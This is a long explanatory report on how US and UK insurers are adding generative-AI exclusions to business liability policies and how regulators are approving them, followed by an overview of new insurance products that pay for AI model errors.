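The Hunton article predicts that Berkley will first use the exclusion to deny coverage for "AI washing" lawsuits, in which shareholders accuse a company of misleading them about its AI. These lawsuits are usually about what executives said, and the AI itself may have worked well or never existed.

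### Hamilton's version

Hamilton Insurance Group has used a third approach. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a blog post by lawyers for policyholders, quotes Hamilton wording that excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the use of generative AI. The definition covers systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to users' prompts, and names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples.

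Hamilton's definition of AI is much narrower than Berkley's, but its phrase "in any way involving" requires the weakest connection to AI of any of these wordings. The reference to prompts could also lead to disputes over agents. Many agents start work when an email arrives or a sensor reading changes, without a person typing a request. A policyholder could argue that such an agent was not responding to a user's prompt. The insurer would probably reply that the prompt was the original instructions somebody wrote for the agent.

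### How close the link must be

Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, explains that courts interpret "arising out of" to require only a causal connection, which is broader than "caused by", the meaning most people would give the phrase. Crawford, a lawyer who advises policyholders, warns that the ISO forms could therefore exclude claims tangentially related to generative AI.

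Suppose a property manager's AI assistant tells a tenant that a lift is safe, and a worn cable then snaps and injures the tenant. The cable is the direct cause. But the tenant would have taken the stairs if the assistant had answered differently, and many courts would consider that a sufficient connection. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's client alert, likewise says that AI may not need to be the only cause of the loss.

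Crawford gives an example from professional liability. An email program suggests a reply that contains a crucial typo, the user sends it unread, and the typo causes a loss. Normally the user would be at fault for not proofreading, but an insurer with a broad AI exclusion could refuse to pay.

Policyholder Pulse says courts have not let insurers use "arising out of" to avoid every claim remotely connected to excluded conduct. They have found cover where the injury could have happened without that conduct, or where the complaint did not clearly fall within the exclusion. Courts also generally read exclusions narrowly, which conflicts with a broad reading of the phrase. Crawford cites both rules in the same article. A company's best guide may be how courts in its state have applied the phrase in older exclusions unrelated to AI.

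Rosanes writes that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could find a later claim on the whole project excluded. But the AI-assisted work must contribute to the claim, according to the research head of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose data Rosanes reports. If AI overestimated how much timber a house needed and bad wiring later burned the house down, the estimate had nothing to do with the fire.

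### What counts as AI

Berkley defines AI as any "machine-based system" that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The system's objectives can be stated or implied. The definition repeats one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023 as a basis for laws and policy. Lawmakers can add exceptions and guidance to such a broad definition, but Berkley's form has neither.

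A bank's credit-scoring model fits this definition well. It infers from past borrowers' records how likely a new applicant is to default, and the bank uses that prediction to decide on the application. Banks were doing this with ordinary statistics decades before chatbots existed. Spam filters and sales forecasts probably fit too. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices probably does not, because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales is harder to classify. Policyholder Pulse makes the same general point that the exclusion, read literally, could cover machine assistance that companies have used for years.

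In *AI Exclusions*, Harrington (2026) tests Berkley's wording by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "a computer or computers". Nobody would buy the resulting policy, because almost everything a business does involves a computer. Harrington expects AI to become similarly hard to avoid. The comparison works better as a forecast than as a description of business today, because many claims still have no connection to AI.

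The Hunton article raises a more practical problem. Few of the brokers, risk managers, claims staff and judges who deal with these policies know how a particular AI system works, but they would have to decide whether a piece of software "infers" anything before they could tell whether the policy covered the loss.

ISO's definition is narrower because it covers only systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses. Independent Agent distinguishes generative AI from "regular AI", which processes data and makes decisions. By that distinction, a credit-scoring model should fall outside the ISO forms. But the forms don't define "responses", and an insurer could argue that a credit score is a response to an application.

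### Agents that act without writing anything

ISO's definition can be hard to apply to AI agents because the harm they cause often comes from their actions. Shumaker notes that an agent may carry out a bad idea as well as recommend it.

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run the heating in an office building. On a freezing night the agent turns off the boiler to save money, the pipes burst, and water ruins a tenant's stock. Coverage A of the landlord's CGL policy would normally cover the tenant's claim for property damage. The agent wrote nothing that anyone read, and the landlord's insurer has attached CG 40 47 to the policy.

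The exclusion probably applies if the agent runs on a large language model. The definition depends on what the system can create, and a language model can create text whether or not it did so that night. The exclusion also refers to damage arising out of the system itself and does not mention its content. Even if content were required, such agents usually operate other software by writing commands, so the insurer could call the command that turned off the boiler "code" or a "response".

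The landlord could argue that the form is aimed at harmful content, because every example in the definition is a kind of content. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide by the construction law firm Cohen Seglias, describes the exclusion as applying to claims from generative AI "outputs", which is closer to the landlord's reading. But the form does not use the word "outputs", so the insurer has the better argument.

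The answer is less certain if the heating system uses machine learning only to forecast the temperature and set the boiler. Such a system produces no text or images, so the insurer would have to argue that a boiler setting is a "response". That reading would make nearly every trained system generative AI and the word "generative" redundant, so a court might well side with the landlord. Under Berkley's definition, the same system would almost certainly count as AI, because it makes decisions that affect a physical environment.

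### A safety plan drafted with AI

Suppose a contractor is building an office block. An employee asks an AI tool to draft the site safety plan, reads the draft and sends it out. A subcontractor's plumber later falls through an uncovered hole in a floor and sues the contractor for $800,000. Without an AI exclusion, the contractor's CGL policy would normally cover the claim. If the contractor's own employee had fallen, workers' compensation insurance would normally pay instead, and these exclusions would not affect that coverage.

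CG 40 48 doesn't affect the plumber's claim, because the claim is for bodily injury. CG 35 08 doesn't affect it either, because that form amends a different policy and the work was still going on. Berkley's exclusion is for policies under which injuries are usually left to the CGL insurer. The exclusion could matter later if shareholders sued the directors for having no rules on the use of AI, because it lists inadequate AI policies and training.

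The remaining exclusion is CG 40 47. The tool wrote text, so it clearly meets its definition of generative AI, and the dispute would be about causation. The table shows how the answer changes with the facts, and what might happen if the CGL policy contained Berkley's or Hamilton's wording instead.

| What went wrong | CG 40 47 | Berkley's wording | Hamilton's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI left out the rule on covering holes, and nobody noticed | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Almost certainly excluded |
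| The plan was right, but a foreman removed the cover | Probably covered | Probably covered, unless the plumber also blames the plan | Uncertain |
| The employee forgot the rule, and the AI only corrected the grammar | Uncertain, but the contractor has the better argument | Uncertain | Probably excluded |

In the first version, the employee's failure to spot the mistake also contributed to the fall, but the mistake began with the AI. Rosanes describes a similar concern in a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells an AI tool for investigating accidents. If a company uses AI to investigate accidents or plan corrective action, and the output contributes to a worker's injury, an insurer may deny the claim under CG 40 47. Cohen Seglias gives other examples from construction, including a flawed structural calculation and an erroneous project schedule.

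If the foreman removed the cover, the AI's plan did not contribute to the fall, so the contractor should win under "arising out of". Under "in any way involving", the insurer could point out that AI wrote the safety plan and that the plan will be evidence in the case. If the AI only corrected the plan's grammar, the plumber would have fallen anyway, but the contractor still used AI on a document central to the lawsuit.

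The insurer must normally prove that an exclusion applies, as Merck's insurers found, so it would also have to show which of these things happened. If the contractor kept no drafts, its insurer may struggle to show what the AI wrote, which would help the contractor.

The insurer may also have to pay the contractor's legal costs even if the contractor later loses the argument over the exclusion. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it is potentially covered. The plumber will probably allege poor supervision and a missing cover, and may not know that the contractor used AI. If the defence costs $150,000 and a court later decides that the injury arose out of AI, the insurer will have paid the $150,000 and the contractor will owe any damages.

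### Policyholders' objections

Lawyers for policyholders argue that a very broad AI exclusion would make the insurance illusory. Courts have often refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover. Policyholder Pulse suggests this argument may be particularly strong for technology companies. If a firm sells only AI software and its E&O policy excludes every product that incorporates AI, it is hard to see what the policy still covers. The argument is much weaker for the contractor, whose CGL policy still covers dropped tools, badly built scaffolding and most other building-site accidents even with CG 40 47 attached.

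A second argument is that courts should resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) says that exclusions must be clear and that courts should give words the meaning an ordinary person would. This argument seems more useful against the definitions of AI than against "arising out of", which courts have interpreted many times. "Responses" in the ISO forms and "infers" in Berkley's are newer and harder to define.

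Many losses also have more than one cause. The plumber's fall could result from a bad plan, a careless foreman and poor lighting. Policyholders' lawyers say an insurer should still pay if a cause unrelated to AI could have produced the injury by itself. States have different rules for losses with both a covered and an excluded cause, so the same accident under the same policy could be covered in one state but not in another.

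Lawyers also use the new exclusions to support claims under older policies. Policyholder Pulse argues that if insurers needed an AI exclusion in 2026, a policy from 2022 or 2023 without one probably covered AI. Crawford and Lathrop GPM make similar arguments. These arguments could matter for years, because most CGL policies cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the lawsuit comes later. If someone is hurt in 2025 and sues in 2027, the 2025 policy would normally apply, and it may not mention AI.

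PropertyCasualty360's analysis could help either side in a dispute over an older policy. It says that ISO's general liability products do not contemplate generative AI and that the endorsements "clarify this intent", which would help the insurer. But it also says that attaching an endorsement will generally reduce coverage because the policy did not previously exclude AI, which would help the policyholder.

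Courts may disagree about AI exclusions, as they have about the "absolute" pollution exclusion. Insurers adopted that exclusion in the 1980s and then cited it in claims over indoor fumes and other everyday accidents. Courts in some states have limited it to traditional environmental pollution, while others have applied it much as written.

### The insurers' case

Insurers reply that they cannot cover a risk they have not priced. Lyons calls the exclusions a rational response to uncertainty and gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line, which could approve a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed. The insurer could then face thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers have little loss history to help them estimate how often that will happen.

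Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that an insurer must be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. If underwriters cannot exclude the part that worries them, he says, "they might just walk away from the risk". The contractor is far better off with a CGL policy that includes CG 40 47 than with no CGL policy, because it still covers most accidents.

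This is a good argument for offering some exclusion, but not for one as broad as CG 40 47 or Berkley's form. An insurer worried about AI-written advertising could use CG 40 48 and still cover bodily injuries. Lam's argument is also weaker when the customer makes only minor use of AI, because the insurer is then excluding a risk that may already have been small.

Verisk's forms are optional, but the insurer decides whether to offer a policy without them. The customer can negotiate or try another insurer. Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM partner who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive. She thinks some insurers may charge extra to cover AI risks instead of excluding them.

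Jones Day suggests asking insurers to delete "arising out of" and "in any way involving", or to add exceptions for incidental AI use and for traditional risks such as bodily injury. Shumaker suggests an exception for AI that a company uses merely as a tool. Either exception would help the contractor, though the parties could dispute what counts as "incidental" or "merely as a tool". Replacing CG 40 47 with CG 40 48 would be simpler and would restore the contractor's cover for the plumber's injury.

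### No court ruling yet

No court appears to have ruled on how any of these exclusions applies to a claim. In July 2026, McMullin told Insurance Journal that no bellwether case had shown how courts would interpret them. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists the breadth of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts will probably face. In December, Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come.

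McMullin expects the first lawsuits to involve E&O and D&O policies. That is plausible because those policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, so an exclusion added in 2026 can affect a lawsuit filed the same year. Under a CGL policy with CG 40 47, someone must usually suffer an injury after the form takes effect and then sue, and the insurer must then refuse to pay. A ruling on Berkley's wording also might not help the contractor much, because the ISO forms define AI differently and apply to other kinds of harm.

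## How widely the exclusions have been approved and adopted

By the end of July 2026, insurers had permission to attach generative AI exclusions to business policies in nearly every US state. Nobody appears to have published how many insurers use these exclusions or how many policies contain them. News reports often treat a form that an insurer has filed with a regulator as if it were already part of customers' policies.

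### From a draft to a customer's policy

An exclusion normally passes through four stages:

1. **A form exists.** ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026, and Verisk filed them with state regulators. Some insurers, such as Berkley, write their own.
2. **A regulator clears it.** An insurer tells each state that it is adopting ISO's form, or submits its own wording. The state's insurance department can approve the filing, object to it or ask for changes.
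3. **An insurer uses it.** The company decides which kinds of customers will get the exclusion.
4. **A policy carries it.** An underwriter attaches the form to one customer's policy, usually at the annual renewal.

States regulate insurance separately, so an insurer that wants to use a form nationwide must go through the second stage about 50 times, under rules that differ by state. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article by the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, explains that under "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set period. Because filing starts that period, insurers have a reason to file early, even if they have not decided whether to use the form.

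Approval does not require an insurer to use an exclusion. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and says underwriters apply such forms case by case. For example, an insurer might add an AI exclusion to a software company's policy but not to a bakery's.

Renewal dates add to the delay. If a state clears an insurer's exclusion in April 2026, a roofing company whose policy renews every 1 March will normally keep its old wording until March 2027. An injury before then would fall under that wording.

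### Why surplus lines insurers can skip the regulator

This process applies to "admitted" insurers, which hold a licence from the state and must file their forms there. Surplus lines insurers, also called non-admitted insurers, mainly take risks that admitted insurers turn down, such as demolition work or a new kind of technology. Most states let them set their own wording and prices without filing either, because standard terms don't suit unusual risks. But their customers get less protection, because the state fund that pays claims when an admitted insurer goes bankrupt usually doesn't cover surplus lines insurers.

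A surplus lines insurer can therefore draft an AI exclusion and attach it to the next policy it sells. Hamilton Select, one such insurer, was introducing an exclusion in January 2025, six months before ISO published its forms. Surplus lines exclusions do not appear in state filing data, so, as Rosanes notes, AI exclusions have probably spread further than the filings show.

### The filings of 2025

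Admitted insurers began filing ISO's forms a month after ISO published them, according to Rosanes. The filings attracted wide attention that November, when *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, in the Financial Times, reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability from AI tools, including chatbots and agents. The article describes requests for permission to exclude cover, although its title suggests that insurers had already withdrawn it.

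AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims related to it would probably increase, according to The Decoder. That explains why AIG wanted the option of excluding AI, but it told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Berkley's intentions are less clear, and Insurance Journal could not reach the company for comment in July 2026. Great American was among the most active filers of new policy forms in early 2026, which shows continued interest but doesn't show that it has used the exclusions.

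### The approvals of 2026

On 23 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. The requests came from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Those states may simply have received the most requests, so they were not necessarily the most lenient.

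Insuraviews, a company that turns insurers' filings into searchable data, found a much lower approval rate when it analysed more than 40,000 forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Regulators had approved just over 41% of the generative AI filings and disapproved less than 1%, according to Big "I".

The two figures are closer than they look. Regulators had neither approved nor disapproved more than half of the filings that Insuraviews counted. Many were probably still under review, since some had arrived only weeks earlier, and others may have been in states that do not formally approve every form. Regulators had approved about 98% of the filings on which they had made a clear decision. The counts also cover different groups of insurers, but both suggest that regulators rarely refuse filings outright.

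According to Insuraviews, about 38% of the 40,000 forms were exclusions, roughly twice as many as the forms that extended coverage. The 38% includes exclusions of every kind, such as those for war, human trafficking and PFAS (a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals), so it is not the share of new forms that exclude AI.

Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. Insuraviews' presenters took this as a sign of coordinated drafting and ISO's influence. Large insurance groups also own many subsidiaries and operate in many states, so they would file far more forms than a small insurer that had made the same decision.

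Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which has the fullest count of AI filings, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record, so in July a Minnesota business was unlikely to find such an exclusion in an admitted insurer's policy.

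### What a record in force means

A September 2026 Insurance Business article by Rosanes cites the same 2,369 records, which are filings that insurers may now use, not policies. Some contain an insurer's own wording instead of ISO's. The article therefore does not support its headline, which says the ISO exclusion is on "thousands of CGL policies".

The number of records is a poor measure of how many policies carry the exclusion. An insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states creates at least 40 records even if it never adds the form to a policy, while another could file in a single state and add the form to 10,000 renewals there. The headline may well be true, but we can't confirm it from filing data.

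### Whether insurers use what they file

As of July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He told Insurance Journal that clients were very interested, but that new endorsements generally attract a lot of interest. The lawyer Alana McMullin thought the filings would probably lead to adoption and expected most lines of insurance to get some version of an AI exclusion. She said nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until renewals came in.

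The remaining evidence comes from people who see policies in use. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a December 2025 article on the OECD's AI website, stated that insurers had not yet formally implemented any exclusions. That may have been true of the large insurers' recent filings, but Hamilton was already using its own exclusion wording by then.

In April 2026 John Farley, who runs the cyber practice at the broker Gallagher, told Business Insurance that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions and that the market was at the very beginning (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*). Brokers place policies with many insurers, so he was well placed to notice a sudden change. Gallagher has also said that the exclusions have started to appear in CGL policies, according to the Australian trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent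 AI risks*.

The law firm Haynes Boone, which advises policyholders, quotes an exclusion from an actual policy, with wording close to Hamilton's. This is good evidence that policies with such exclusions exist, but one example cannot show how common they are.

Later evidence also points to a gradual spread. In September, the Insurance Business article *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) summarised a think tank's findings as "most carriers are silent on AI". In December, Lyons wrote that insurers were "starting" to address AI explicitly and still described ISO's forms as optional.

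Competition among insurers and resistance from large brokers may be keeping filed exclusions out of policies. Business insurance was getting cheaper and easier to buy in 2026, so an insurer risked losing customers to rivals if it insisted on a broad exclusion. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said there had been very few claims so far. Marsh has an interest in keeping its clients' policies broad, but it is also large enough to bargain for broad coverage.

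An insurer can file for AI exclusions and still cover some AI incidents. Chubb did both, though the coverage it agreed to leaves out events that could affect many customers at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

### Claims that "most" policies exclude AI

Some guides for businesses claim much wider adoption than this evidence supports. *AI policy exclusions*, an online guide, says that most CGL policies sold or renewed in 2026 "carry, or will carry" an AI exclusion. It gives no figure, and the words "or will carry" make the claim partly a forecast.

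Some of these claims may come from a law firm's estimate, cited by PYMNTS, that roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. That estimate covers the use of ISO's wording in general, and an insurer can use ISO's basic CGL form for every customer without ever attaching CG 40 47.

The closest thing to a survey is Gallagher's study of businesses and insurance professionals around the world. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports the study's finding that most policy wordings did not specifically address AI. One in five of the insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses. But Gallagher published the study in February, when few policies had renewed since ISO's forms took effect, so it provides only a baseline.

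In Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 35% of respondents expected AI exclusions and 40% expected new policies for AI risks. These figures are predictions and don't measure the share of policies with exclusions.

By December 2026, nearly every annual policy had come up for renewal since ISO's forms took effect, so insurers and large brokers could count the exclusions in their own files. They do not appear to have published any totals. Exclusions may become more common in the January 2027 renewals, because many policies renew on 1 January and many approvals came too late for that date in 2026. CSIS thinks the next round could be the first in which AI exclusions are the norm, which is plausible given the number of approved forms. The evidence so far shows only that some policies exclude generative AI and that many more insurers could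 add the exclusion at short notice.

### What US regulators have said

State regulators have mostly allowed the exclusions. One of Insuraviews' presenters said regulators see the forms as "a standard risk management tool" rather than a restriction of coverage. CSIS notes that state regulators oversee insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but do not generally tell insurers which risks to accept. An approval therefore means that a form met the state's rules, not that the regulator thinks businesses should go without AI cover.

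According to Big "I", states have rejected AI exclusions for being too broad, for defining generative AI poorly or not at all, and for conflicting with new state laws on AI. Some states also objected to wording that removed the insurer's duty to defend the policyholder. Such wording could leave the contractor in the safety-plan example to pay its own $150,000 in legal costs, even if nobody had yet shown that AI contributed to the plumber's fall.

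Regulators probably raise these objections more often than the low rate of formal disapproval suggests. An insurer that receives a critical letter from a regulator can revise its wording or withdraw the filing, and neither counts as a disapproval. An insurer may also use a narrower exclusion in one state than in others where the same company operates.

In December 2023 the state regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI with standards for governance, testing and bias. As CSIS explains, the bulletin applies to insurers' own use of AI, for example in setting prices or handling claims. It does not address whether insurers should cover other companies' AI.

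The NAIC's main AI project in 2026 has the same focus. About 12 states have been testing its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary* (2026) describes the tool's use in market conduct examinations, which check how insurers treat customers. A regulator could use the tool to ask how an insurer's claims software works without ever discussing the AI exclusion in the insurer's policies.

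CSIS wants the NAIC to set up a working group with the federal government before insurers write the current exclusions into a second generation of forms. State insurance departments review filings one at a time, so none is responsible for assessing how businesses would be affected if every insurer adopted the same exclusion.

### Lloyd's and the UK regulator

Neither Lloyd's nor the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) appears to have issued instructions on silent AI like those it gave on silent cyber.

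In May 2026 Rachel Turk, who oversees market performance at Lloyd's, said that AI was raising new questions about potential coverage (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). Insurance Times reported that Turk also said Lloyd's was working with the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriting firms, to clarify what cyber policies cover.

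The association had taken up AI wording the month before, at its forum on 21 April. A lawyer from DAC Beachcroft spoke about how to define AI, what an absolute exclusion might look like and which questions to put to applicants. The slides, *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), present these as topics for discussion. In the meantime, Lloyd's underwriters can write their own exclusions, including for US customers who buy surplus lines policies.

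In January 2026, the PRA set out its priorities for insurers in a letter to their chief executives (Truran and Khan, 2026, *Letter from Gareth Truran and Shoib Khan*). AI is one of the priorities for most general insurers, according to a summary by the consultancy LCP, *PRA regulatory priorities for general insurers 2026*. The PRA and the Bank of England also promised ministers, in a separate letter, that they would pay more attention to AI risks in supervision, but that letter is about the safe adoption of AI by financial firms, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). As in the United States, UK supervisors have said more about how insurers use AI than about whether they cover it.

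### Who is most likely to have lost cover without noticing

In an interview with Hinton (2026) for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that companies have lost protection "unbeknownst to them" and often without notice. She also warns that insurers have not necessarily implemented a filed exclusion. Kenneally gives no figure for the companies affected and has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company, DLTASKOP, aims to help underwriters assess AI risks. Still, her description is most plausible for small businesses.

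Small contractors are especially exposed to these exclusions. Of the 4,078 records that Trades Coverage found, 3,955 were for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Large construction companies employ risk managers who can follow the filings, but a small contractor usually depends on its broker, as Rosanes notes. In a survey of more than 1,000 people in the industry, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier. Estimating costs and managing bids were the most common uses of AI. Trades Coverage found no separate policy from an admitted insurer that would restore the excluded cover for contractors.

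A business may also use AI without having chosen to. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that the exclusion can apply to AI features in email, document and customer-management software that a company already pays for. A software update can add such features, so an owner who tells a broker that the business doesn't use AI may be wrong. The article cites a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 58% of small businesses used generative AI in 2025, up from 23% in 2023.

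Larger companies may lose cover first in their umbrella or excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of the main policy. Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for these policies, according to Insuraviews. Suppose a company has a $1 million CGL policy without an AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one. If the company loses a $3 million injury case in which AI clearly contributed to the accident, the CGL insurer pays $1 million, the umbrella insurer pays nothing, and the company owes the other $2 million.

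Companies can check for an AI exclusion in the list of forms that comes with every policy. ISO's broadest one is listed as CG 40 47 01 26, where the last four digits give the edition date, January 2026. Big "I" advises agents to compare form numbers and edition dates at each renewal and to read any form they do not recognise. An insurer's own exclusion is harder to spot because it may have an unfamiliar number.

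An overlooked AI exclusion can cause problems for contractors on public projects even before anyone is injured. Many public agencies require a standard ISO CGL policy and assume that it covers injuries and property damage broadly, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*. The certificate that a contractor gives the agency normally shows the policy type and limits, but may not mention an AI exclusion. The contractor could then appear to meet the contract's insurance requirements while lacking some of the cover the agency expects.

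## What the new AI policies pay for

Insurers now sell three kinds of cover for AI errors. Performance cover pays when a model turns out to be less accurate than promised. Standalone liability cover pays when somebody sues over what an AI system did. Some insurers have instead added AI wording to their existing professional, cyber and other policies. A company that buys one of these may still not be covered for the mistake its agent is most likely to make.

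Most public information about these products comes from their sellers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 products, existing policy types and exclusions with 55 ways in which AI can cause losses. It counts a risk as covered if an insurer's public material named it, and warns that a count based on actual contracts would be substantially lower. Armilla likewise says on its website that the descriptions there do not change the terms of any policy.

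### Performance cover

Munich Re has sold performance cover since 2018, when it insured an anti-fraud model, and now calls it aiSure. The typical buyer is an AI vendor whose customers doubt that its product works. The cover operates in four steps:

1. The vendor promises its customer a certain level of accuracy and agrees to pay compensation if the model falls short.
2. The insurer compares the model's past predictions with what actually happened, to judge whether the promise is realistic.
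3. After the sale, the parties keep comparing predictions with outcomes.
4. If the model misses the agreed level, the vendor owes its customer compensation and the insurer bears the cost.

A vendor's errors and omissions (E&O) policy often would not pay this compensation, because these policies typically exclude liability the vendor takes on by contract, as Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* points out.

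The agreed measure depends on the product. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives three examples from Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer that began selling this cover with Munich Re's help in early 2026. The promise might be that a property valuation model will come within 10% of the final sale price, that a quality-control system will find 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic writes the figure into the policy and offers up to €15 million in cover.

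Suppose a vendor guarantees an online shop that its software will catch 98% of fraudulent payments. Over a year, criminals attempt 100,000 payments of $100 each. At 98%, the software would miss 2,000 payments and the shop would lose $200,000. But it catches only 95%, so it misses 5,000 payments and the shop loses $500,000, which is $300,000 more than if the software had met the guarantee.

How much the shop receives depends on the guarantee. If the vendor promised to make up the shortfall, it owes the shop $300,000, and the insurer pays that amount minus any retention. But Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the payout equals "the losses incurred", which could mean the full $500,000. On that reading, the shop would get nothing if the software caught exactly 98% and $210,000 if it caught 97.9%. Because such a small difference could change the payout so much, the vendor and the shop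 should agree in advance on whose records they will use and how they will count disputed payments.

These policies can pay without anyone having to sue or prove that the vendor was careless. Michael Berger, who led Munich Re's AI insurance team, explained in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024) that a policy can pay either for each error or once the error rate crosses a threshold. A policy that pays for each error suits a vendor that promises no errors. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 100% guarantee for software that detects faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for card fraud prevention.

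### The claims Munich Re has described

Berger described two situations that had led to claims, without saying how much Munich Re paid. In one, a fraud detection model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained, and its performance dropped. Neither the data scientists nor the data was at fault.

When a guarantee covers few events, a model can easily fall short of it by chance. A model that catches 98% of fraud attempts on average will miss three or more out of 100 about a third of the time. Over 100,000 attempts, chance has almost no effect on the percentage.

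In the other situation, the relationship between the model's input and the correct output changed, and the client's monitoring did not detect the change quickly enough. The client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance, and during that time more of the automated decisions it made with the model were wrong than expected. Insurers call this kind of decline "model drift".

Both claims concerned models that make many similar predictions. Most of the customers named on Munich Re's *aiSure* page also work with such models. SeismicAI detects earthquakes, for example, and LiveEO uses satellite images to identify deforestation. An earlier customer, TWAICE, estimates the condition of electric car batteries, according to Carrier Management (2022). Such predictions are easy to check later.

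Armilla sells a similar warranty to AI vendors, described in its *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*. Armilla and Munich Re both list the loan software company MKIII as a client on their websites, so adding up their named clients would overstate the size of the market.

### Insuring a company's own AI

A company can also buy aiSure for losses from AI it uses itself, including lost revenue and business interruption. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with an AI model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

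This test is harder to apply than a catch rate. Suppose the model values a house at $500,000, the borrower defaults, and the house sells for $400,000. House prices may have fallen since the loan was made, so the bank would have to show that a human valuer would have valued the house more accurately on the day of the loan.

This kind of cover might have helped the retailer whose agent bought too many patio heaters. The retailer and Munich Re would first have had to agree on how accurate the agent's demand forecasts should be. The policy might then have paid if the forecasts were unusually bad over a whole season, but not for one poor order in an otherwise normal year.

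### Why generative AI is harder to insure this way

Unlike a fraud detector, which is either right or wrong about a payment, a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to the same question. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore sets two conditions for covering a generative model: somebody must suffer damage, and the model must have missed its agreed performance measure. It recommends tying the measure to a single task, limiting the topics and format of users' questions, and defining precisely what counts as a false answer.

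An agent that only handles refund requests could meet these requirements. An office assistant that reads email, books travel and edits files would be much harder to insure, because doing one task well is weak evidence that it will do the others well.

Many products also run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may change without telling the vendor. If that model is getting worse, Munich Re suggests raising the price, changing the guaranteed level or pausing the cover. Pausing protects the insurer, but the vendor's customers could lose the guarantee just as errors become more likely. A buyer should therefore check who decides on a pause and how much notice the insurer must give.

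### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025. It covers a company's legal costs and damages when a customer or another outsider sues because an AI system underperformed. Insurance Journal reported that the specialist insurer Chaucer was leading the insurers behind the policy, and that US companies could buy it for claims anywhere in the world. The insurers AXIS Capital and Convex also back the policy, and Armilla now sells it through brokers in the United States and Canada.

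Armilla's maximum limit was US$15 million at launch, according to *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2025). In January 2026, Armilla announced an increase to $25 million (Armilla, 2026). Its product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, also gives a limit of $5 million per model. A company whose only AI system is a customer service agent can therefore get up to $5 million in cover, and it would need at least five insured models to use the full $25 million.

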